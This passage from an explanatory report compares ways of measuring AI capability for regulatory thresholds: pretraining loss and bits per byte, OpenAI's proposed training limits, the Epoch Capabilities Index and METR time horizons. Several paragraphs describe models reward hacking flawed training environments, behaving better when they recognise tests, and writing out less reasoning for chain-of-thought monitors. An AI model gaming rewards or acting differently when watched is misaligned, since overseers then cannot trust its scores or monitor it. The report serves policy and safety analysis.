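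The lower threshold would make up for some of the progress in methods, but perhaps not for long. A tenfold cut offsets about two years of progress if methods improve threefold a year, and one year if they improve tenfold. The figure of 10²⁶ dates from a 2023 US executive order, so at either rate a developer could already reach more capability without crossing the new threshold than it could under the old one when the government chose it. The lower threshold would also cover more models that pose little risk. That is the better mistake for a first filter, since it means developers do some extra testing on harmless models, whereas a dangerous model that stays below the threshold may get no outside scrutiny at all.

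## Could pretraining loss serve as the shared unit?

Pretraining loss could serve as a shared unit for the first stage of training if laboratories measured it on the same text and reported it per byte. The figures OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 can't be compared this way. Pretraining loss also leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the recent progress.

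### From probabilities to loss

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible token a probability of coming next. The loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability of "chocolate", and takes the negative of its natural logarithm. The loss is the average over all the tokens:

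loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

If the model gives "really" a probability of 0.4, "like" 0.8 and "chocolate" 0.5, the three terms are 0.92, 0.22 and 0.69, and the loss is their average, 0.61. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

The loss is measured in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm instead of base 2. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here the perplexity is 1.84, so the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice between 1.84 equally likely tokens. The loss is also called "log-perplexity" or "cross-entropy loss".

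A model that predicts text well can also compress it. A program can give short codes to the tokens the model expects, so that a token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, specifying one of the roughly 100,000 tokens GPT-4 uses takes about 16 bits with no information, and about 11 bits if one knows how common each token is. OpenAI's GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904 nats on the company's test text, or about 1.3 bits per token.

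### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a measure that developers could share. He thinks modern AI's intelligence comes mostly from training a compressor on a very large amount of data, and that the other methods mainly make use of it. He therefore thinks anyone following AI's progress should track how good the compressors are.

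According to 机器之心, Pachocki gives several reasons to prefer pretraining loss to benchmarks. Loss summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number, and it remains informative after models get nearly every question on a benchmark right. It might help developers anticipate abilities that nobody has thought to test. They can also measure it before reinforcement learning, a stage that may carry risks of its own.

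He also wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the full passage, in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. That range includes the loss at which perplexity is exactly 2, or one bit per token.

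Pachocki concedes that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects today's auditing methods to work less well by then, as models get better at noticing tests. Publishing the figures helps OpenAI's competitors, though he thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company also admits to using only a small amount of text for its test.

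Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is a serious problem for a limit based on loss. Seismologists could calibrate their formula for Kazakhstan with Soviet explosions of known yield, but nobody can determine which capabilities appear at a loss of 0.69 until someone has trained a model that reaches it.

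### Bits per byte

OpenAI's GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, has a loss of 0.279. Readers can infer almost nothing from this gap about which model predicts better, because each company measured its models on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict than other code. The two companies also split text into tokens differently.

Suppose one company's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, treats "chocolate" as a single token, and the model gives it a probability of 0.5. The loss on that token is 0.69 nats. Another company's tokenizer splits the word into "choc" and "olate", and its model gives the first piece a probability of 0.5 and the second, which is easy to guess after "choc", almost 1. The total loss is still about 0.69 nats, but averaged over two tokens it is 0.35, half the first model's average, even though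 the second model predicted the word no better.

The way to remove this effect is to divide by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Computers store text in bytes, usually one for each letter of English, and a text has the same number of bytes however a model cuts it up. If a text has *n* tokens and *B* bytes, the total is loss × *n* nats. One nat is 1 / ln 2 bits, so

bits per byte = (loss × *n*) / (ln 2 × *B*) = loss / (0.693 × bytes per token)

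Take two models tested on the same text. Model A has a loss of 0.90 nats per token, and its tokens average 4 bytes. Model B has a loss of 0.75, and its tokens average 3 bytes. Then

A: 0.90 / (0.693 × 4) = 0.325 bits per byte

B: 0.75 / (0.693 × 3) = 0.361 bits per byte

Model B has the lower loss but compresses data less well. A program using model B would need about 45,000 bytes to store a million-byte file, compared with about 41,000 using model A. If developers had agreed on a limit of 0.80 nats per token, it would stop model B but allow model A.

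Davidmanheim raised this problem on the day of the proposal, noting that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear closer to any limit stated per token. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. The arithmetic is easy, but an outsider can't do it without knowing the bytes per token on each company's test text.

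The figures behind the published gap may be in different units. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that each laboratory measures loss on its own data in its own units. If GPT-4o's 0.904 is in nats per token, it would come to 0.326 bits per byte at 4 bytes per token, which is not far from Anthropic's figures. Most of the gap could therefore come from the difference in units, or from differences in tokens and test text.

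A change of tokenizer can also distort comparisons between one company's own models. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its series for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the later models would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they are.

### A common test text

If every laboratory reported bits per byte on one agreed text, the differences in test text and tokenizer would disappear. Laboratories would still have to agree on procedural details, such as how much preceding text a model may see before each prediction.

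In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov has already measured the loss of the base models behind 19 systems whose parameters anyone can download. The models have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov adjusted the losses for each tokenizer and used three collections of text (web pages, computer code and a miscellaneous set), all newer than anything the models had trained on.

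One criticism of OpenAI's choice of text is that developers have been training their models on more code, so a falling loss on code might reflect that emphasis rather than a general improvement. In Ivanov's data, the three collections gave very similar results, although single datasets agreed less well. For these models, at least, it made little difference whether the test text was code.

Keeping the test text unseen is difficult. Once a text is public, it may enter later models' training data, and those models would then predict it partly from memory. OpenAI's private code avoids most of this risk, but nobody outside the company can check the result. An independent body could hold a secret text and bring it to each laboratory, if the laboratories let it run their unreleased models. The body would need new text from time to time. Because some texts are harder to predict than others, it would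 also have to retest old models on the new text to keep the series comparable.

Mowshowitz wants every leading laboratory to publish its losses without waiting until the figures can be compared, because he thinks the most useful information is how loss changes from one model to the next in the same family. Those changes would show whether a laboratory was speeding up, but they couldn't be used to hold two laboratories to the same limit.

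### A sudden fall in loss

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, made this kind of comparison within OpenAI's series. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

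The unreleased model, from November 2026, has a loss of 0.732. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70, the start of Pachocki's range, about two and a half months later, and 0.68 after four months. At the old rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and well over two years to reach 0.68.

The new line may not hold if extended very far, because it is based on a small test text and on models spanning less than a year. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

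gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Having solved its problems, the company could apply all the delayed work, and the computing power it had built up, within a few months. In that case the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and it should flatten when the backlog runs out. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks METR should have included it among the explanations.

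No single conversion factor from loss to capability fits both the period since early 2026 and the years before it. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that OpenAI's loss has been falling roughly 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026, while scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number, have not sped up nearly as much. For the earlier period, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable.

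### Anthropic's figures

On 4 December Kaplan answered Pachocki by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He considers it a much better guide to capability than total training compute, but he argued that a limit should not depend on loss alone.

His data also provide a partial check on gw's explanation. According to the figures 机器之心 takes from the charts, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.025 a year. The loss fell faster later in 2026, mainly in unreleased models, where it went from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November. Anthropic's released models show nothing like OpenAI's sevenfold break in February, which suggests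 that much of that break came from OpenAI's own circumstances.

Faisal notes that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared. Percentage changes are safer to compare than differences because they don't depend on the unit. OpenAI's loss fell by 16 percent from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 15 percent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, over roughly the same period. Even this comparison is rough, because the amount of loss that no training can remove may differ between the two companies' texts.

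Kaplan set the losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Loss on its developer's own code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
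| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The index scores are not quite comparable between companies, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. This doesn't affect comparisons between models from the same company.

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. The same happened on a smaller scale across the three Sonnet models. Both figures improved across the Fable models, but the ratio between the improvements varied. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the index rose 4.7 points while the loss fell by 0.002. From Fable 5.2 to the unreleased model, the index rose 6.9 points while the loss fell by 0.012. A conversion factor based on the first pair would be about four times as large as one based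 on the second.

### Objections to a limit on loss

Kaplan's first objection, based on these figures, is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. If developers had agreed not to train models with a loss below 0.89 on OpenAI's text, they could not have trained GPT-4.5, whose loss is 0.876, but they could have trained o3, which scores 12 points higher. Faisal reports that Kaplan concluded that loss usually sets a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum. A good base model is at least fairly capable, but a mediocre one may become very capable with enough further training.

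His second objection is that a limit would give laboratories a reason to distort the measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Laboratories now want a low loss because it usually means a better model, but under a limit they would want to report a high one. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could raise the figure without weakening the finished product, and might do so through ordinary engineering choices without intending to cheat. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by raising it. To lower a score on a capability index, a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about it, and auditors would be more likely to notice the lie.

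Critics of the limit and people more sympathetic to it agree that a developer could manipulate the loss. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, expects that a developer could easily raise the loss while doing only trivial damage to the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, but accepts that a developer could easily spoil its result on a particular text if it set out to. A common text held by an outside body would make it harder for developers to make quiet choices about the test, but would not prevent choices made during training.

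Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone could make AI more dangerous. Laboratories would build smaller base models and compensate with more intensive reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. If an environment's scoring is flawed, intensive training can teach the model to raise its score instead of doing what its developers want. Kaplan links some recent cases of misbehaviour to faulty environments.

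As evidence, Kaplan gives the results of automated audits of four Claude models that went through the same later training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the weakest base model, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The trend fits his prediction, but it covers only four models, all from one company. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, adds that Kaplan describes his evidence as preliminary and circumstantial.

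OpenAI has found, however, that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan acknowledges this, and also that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. He replies that monitoring models can improve along with the models they watch. It is not yet known whether they would keep pace, and Pachocki's milestones are supposed to settle that before anyone crosses a limit.

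### How much a limit could still achieve

A limit that ignores reinforcement learning might slow progress without stopping it, and Ivanov has estimated by how much. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from the loss of its base model and its release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a whole improved by 13.3 points a year, so

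6.9 ÷ 13.3 = 0.52

and progress at a fixed loss was about half as fast as progress overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the pace. The effect might well be smaller, because laboratories that could no longer improve their base models would put more effort into everything else. The estimate also comes from open models and may not apply to those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

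Halving the pace would be worthwhile to people who think AI is moving too fast to control. In *Preliminary analysis of capping pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Thomas Larsen accepts that the limit may be incomplete and open to manipulation, but still thinks it would be good. He also describes a problem he calls algorithmic overhang. While laboratories obeyed the limit, their researchers would keep finding better methods, so the gap between what they could train and what they had trained would grow. Capability could then jump when the limit rose or collapsed.

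Stein-Perlman sees this as a reason to prefer other measures, such as caps on computing power. He also doubts that developers will soon find strong evidence that exceeding a limit is safe, even if it is. Larsen replies that almost every proposal creates some overhang, except extreme ones such as destroying a share of the world's AI chips. He also expects a limit to slow the search for better methods once AI does much of the research, because the models doing that research would be less capable.

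Larsen would support the limit much more strongly if it came with rules to slow the build-up of unused methods. One rule would move computing power away from research, and another would make a company wait before using a new model internally. The waiting period would apply regardless of the model's loss, so the company could not avoid it by raising the reported loss or relying on reinforcement learning.

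## How do capability indices put different tests on one scale?

A capability index puts different tests on one scale by working out how much harder one test is than another from the scores of models that took several of them. The best known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR instead grades tasks by how long they take a human expert. Neither method produces numbers that can be added together like tons of TNT, although they look like amounts.

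### Ability, difficulty and slope

A benchmark does little to distinguish between models far above or below its level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0 percent on it, though GPT-2 is much more capable. On an easy test, two strong models would both score nearly 100 percent. An index that covers several years therefore has to combine tests of different difficulty, but few models have taken all of them.

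Examiners in schools have the same problem when pupils sit different papers, and the index borrows their solution, item response theory. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

If a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50 percent. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

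| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates two models near 145 better than WeirdML does. WeirdML is more useful for models farther from 145, which would all score close to 0 or 100 percent on ARC-AGI.

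Epoch AI adjusts some scores before putting them on one scale. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25 percent, so 25 percent counts as 0. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43 percent of its main problems, so the highest possible score was 57 percent. A raw score of 40 percent therefore counts as 70 percent. If a model has run at several levels of effort, Epoch AI takes its best score on each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, with index scores for 264 models.

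### Linking models that took different tests

Suppose an easy test and a hard test each have a slope of 0.1. Model P took only the easy test and scored 50 percent. Model R took only the hard test and scored 75 percent. Model Q took both and scored 75 percent on the easy test and 25 percent on the hard one.

Solving the formula for ability gives

*C* − *D* = ln(score / (1 − score)) / *α*

This is ln(3) / 0.1, or 11 points, for a score of 75 percent, and −11 for a score of 25 percent. Q is therefore 11 points above the easy test and 11 below the hard one, so the hard test is 22 points harder. P is level with the easy test, and R is 11 points above the hard one. R is therefore 33 points more capable than P, although they never took the same test.

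The result depends heavily on Q. If Q had scored 35 percent on the hard test by luck, that test would look easier, and R's lead over P would shrink from 33 points to 28. The result also depends on the slopes; if the hard test had a slope of 0.2, the lead would be 22 points.

One linking model can't determine the slopes, so the real index needs many. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. A computer program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. It uses no information about the models' release dates, developers or training compute. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores are between 10 and 90 percent.

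### Two anchor models

The example gives only the differences between P, Q and R. P could be at 0 or at 1,000, as long as every other ability and difficulty shifted by the same amount. The points could also be larger or smaller, because multiplying every ability and difficulty by ten and dividing every slope by ten leaves the expected scores unchanged. Someone has to choose both the zero and the size of a point, as the makers of the Celsius scale did using the temperatures at which water freezes and boils.

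Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The gap of 0.84 became 20 points, so one of the old units is worth 23.8 points. GPT-4o, at 1.77 on the old scale, converts to

130 + (1.77 − 1.81) × 23.8 = 129.0

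which is close to its published score of 128.8.

Epoch AI calls the scale arbitrary and may change the anchors as it adds models and benchmarks. The anchors also need a definition, because *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gave a score of 150 to GPT-5 at medium effort, while a later list gives 150 to GPT-5 at high effort.

### Error ranges and drift

Epoch AI publishes a range for each model that should contain its true position with 90 percent probability. The two anchors have no range, because the other ranges describe positions relative to them. Two of its lists, one with models up to December 2025 and one that continues into August 2026, show how the values have moved:

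| Model | Earlier list | Later list | 90 percent range in later list |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 |
| o4-mini | 144.9 | 146.4 | 144.2 to 147.9 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 150 | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | 151.7 to 155.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not yet released | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The ranges are widest far from the anchors. Fable 5 had the highest score in the later list, but its range includes the scores of GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing two models by their separate ranges is imprecise, because some errors affect both models alike. Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the current statistical method also allows direct comparisons.

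GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro changed places between the two lists. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds data, so a model's score can change even if its own test results do not. The number of benchmarks has grown quickly, from 41 in Epoch AI's *Overview* of June 2026 to 59. The new statistical method may also explain some of the movement.

New models can change the estimated difficulty of old tests. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all models had scored close to zero on them. The scale also depends on which tests are included. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves and entered them separately, that benchmark would have about twice the weight.

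The ton of TNT does not drift in this way, because its size is fixed by definition. The index fixes the numbers 130 and 150, but the difference in ability between the two anchor models is a measurement. Suppose new tests showed that this difference was 10 percent larger than Epoch AI had thought, compared with the other gaps. Each point would then stand for more ability, and a model at 165 would fall to

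150 + 15 / 1.1 = 163.6

without anyone having retested it. A law with a threshold of 164 points would have to name a version of the index, or a model could drop below the threshold because of tests that other models had taken.

### Hours of human work

METR measures difficulty with people instead. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from human time. The curve has the form

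chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)))

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* is a slope. This is the same kind of curve as in the Epoch index, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. If *h* is 2 hours and *β* is 0.6, the model has a 65 percent chance on a one-hour task and a 23 percent chance on an eight-hour one. Its 80 percent horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds four times in five, is only 24 minutes.

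Hours are attractive because people already know what an hour of work is, while an index score of 150 means nothing without other scores for comparison. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considers METR's approach the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. Hours also have a true zero, and a task that takes a person two hours still takes two hours after new models come out.

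The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR compares models with people who are new to a project, such as freelancers, who take longer than someone who knows it well. The tasks in its main suite are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results.

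A model that succeeds "half the time" on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The time horizons of 2026

Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. It estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours.

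The ranges were so wide because METR had too few long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with this set.

In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models were weaker where the work required judgment. The main result, which Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, is that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can finish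 has been doubling every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

METR's estimates have also shifted when its methods changed. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimates changed mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. It added that most other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower the recent 50 percent horizons, and that many would raise the 80 percent ones. A model's horizon is a measurement, like an explosive's conversion factor, so it can change with the method even though the hour, like the official ton of TNT, is a fixed unit.

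The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

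### Adding and doubling

Two 10-kiloton bombs release as much energy as one 20-kiloton bomb. FLOP add up in the same way, so a regulator could limit the total compute that a company uses in a year. Index points don't add up, and a score of 180 is not twice a score of 90, because the ratio between two scores depends entirely on where the scale's zero is. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, the same scores are about 3.9 and 0.13, and the first is 30 times the second.

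Differences between scores are more meaningful. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to reason. The first rate would still be more than twice the second if the index used a different zero or a different size of point.

On any one benchmark, equal differences in index score also multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers by the same factor. With a slope of 0.1, ten more points multiply it by 2.7, whether the model starts at 100 or 140. This follows from the shape of the curve Epoch AI chose, and a different curve would space the models differently. Ten points at the top of the scale may matter much more in practice than ten at the bottom.

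Adding two models' index scores also doesn't give the score of the pair working together. Suppose each model scores 50 percent on a test with a slope of 0.1. If they fail on the same questions, the pair does no better than either one. If their failures are independent and something can pick out the right answer whenever either model finds it, the pair scores 75 percent, which corresponds to an index score 11 points higher.

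Time horizons can't be added the way hours can. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could each solve one. For the same reason, two models with four-hour horizons are not equivalent to one model with an eight-hour horizon.

The two scales are related, at least roughly. Ho and colleagues found that ability scores explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the horizon. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives that model a score of 166, which is 16 points above GPT-5. The rule would predict a horizon of

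2.28 hours × 2^(16/5) = 21 hours

or about half a working week, while METR's result was about a full one. An error of one doubling is small beside METR's error ranges, but it would matter for a legal limit stated in hours. The two measures are no longer fully independent either, because METR's time horizons are now one of the 59 benchmarks in the index.

### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic computes its own version of the Epoch index, which oaoage calls the AECI. Two online notes on Anthropic's Mythos Preview report, *Epoch AI* and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describe the method. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and applied it to about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data. It also added its own tests, which make up most of the hundreds of benchmarks in its version.

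Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both indices, and the scores for older models are similar. For recent Claude models they are far apart:

| Model | Epoch AI's index | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128.8 | 127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 140.5 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 149 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 174.6 |

On Epoch AI's index, Fable 5.1 is 2 points behind GPT-6 Astra. A reader who compared Fable 5.1's score from Kaplan with GPT-6 Astra's from Epoch AI would instead put Fable 5.1 almost 9 points ahead.

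Few models and tests appear in both Anthropic's internal data and the public data, so the link between the two datasets depends on few results, like the link between P and R. Most of the tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain, and other reasonable selections of tests could have raised or lowered that score. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation without Anthropic's private results. Anthropic used its best internal configuration for its own models, which may also account for part of the gap.

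The two indices can give different answers on whether progress has sped up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that growth on Anthropic's index rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, or from 15.7 to 67.4 if it changed with Opus 4.6. The post converts the larger acceleration into a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview, well above METR's range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites outside estimates that put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index, with no acceleration.

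## What does a single capability number leave out?

A single capability number leaves out the differences between models that are equally capable overall, such as one being better at hacking and another at biology. Most statistical studies find that one general ability accounts for between half and four-fifths of the variation in test scores. The rest is small enough to ignore for many purposes, but it may determine whether a model is dangerous in a particular field. Ho and colleagues, who designed Epoch AI's index, assume that one number describes each model, but they note that model A may beat model B at coding and lose to it at understanding images.

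### How to count abilities

Researchers study this question with factor analysis, which psychologists developed to find out whether people who do well on one kind of mental test also do well on others. The analysis starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. If the scores in two columns usually rise and fall together, the two tests may depend on the same underlying ability, which statisticians call a factor. Researchers look for the factor that explains the most shared variation, then look for another in what remains. Principal component analysis is similar but also includes the variation unique to each test.

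A large first component mostly reflects high correlations between the tests. If *n* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component accounts for

share = (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

of the total variation. For twelve unrelated tests this is 1/12, or 8 percent. If their correlation is 0.79, it is 81 percent.

Those figures are close to the ones in Zhu (2026), *One Capability or Many*, which covers twelve benchmarks from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The main sample has 96 configurations, each a model at one level of effort. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The first component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variation and the second for 7.6 percent. The second would have needed about 13 percent to stand out from what random data produce, so by the usual rule there was only one factor.

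*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) describes three components of the test scores of 77 open models that had only been pretrained. The first was roughly an average of all the tests, and within each model family it rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. The second put more weight on mathematics and coding, and the third mainly on programming.

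| Study | Models | Tests | First component or factor | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% | Reasoning, then programming; the top three explain about 97% |
| Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half | A borderline second component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% | Nothing distinguishable from chance |
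| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79.4% | Nothing distinguishable from chance |

The last two studies both used scores from Artificial Analysis, so they are not independent confirmations. Epoch AI's figure is probably lower because it used a wider range of tests, including video, games and computer use. Its table also had many gaps, which Epoch AI filled with estimates based on similar models.

### What remains after general ability

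In Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, the second component had positive weights for office work and operating a computer, and negative weights for video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The analyst first described it as being good at multi-step tasks but bad at vision and maths. A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all OpenAI's. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's decision to focus on coding.

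Epoch AI's index is anchored to two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are at opposite ends of this second component. The size of an index point therefore depends partly on how many tests of office work the index includes.

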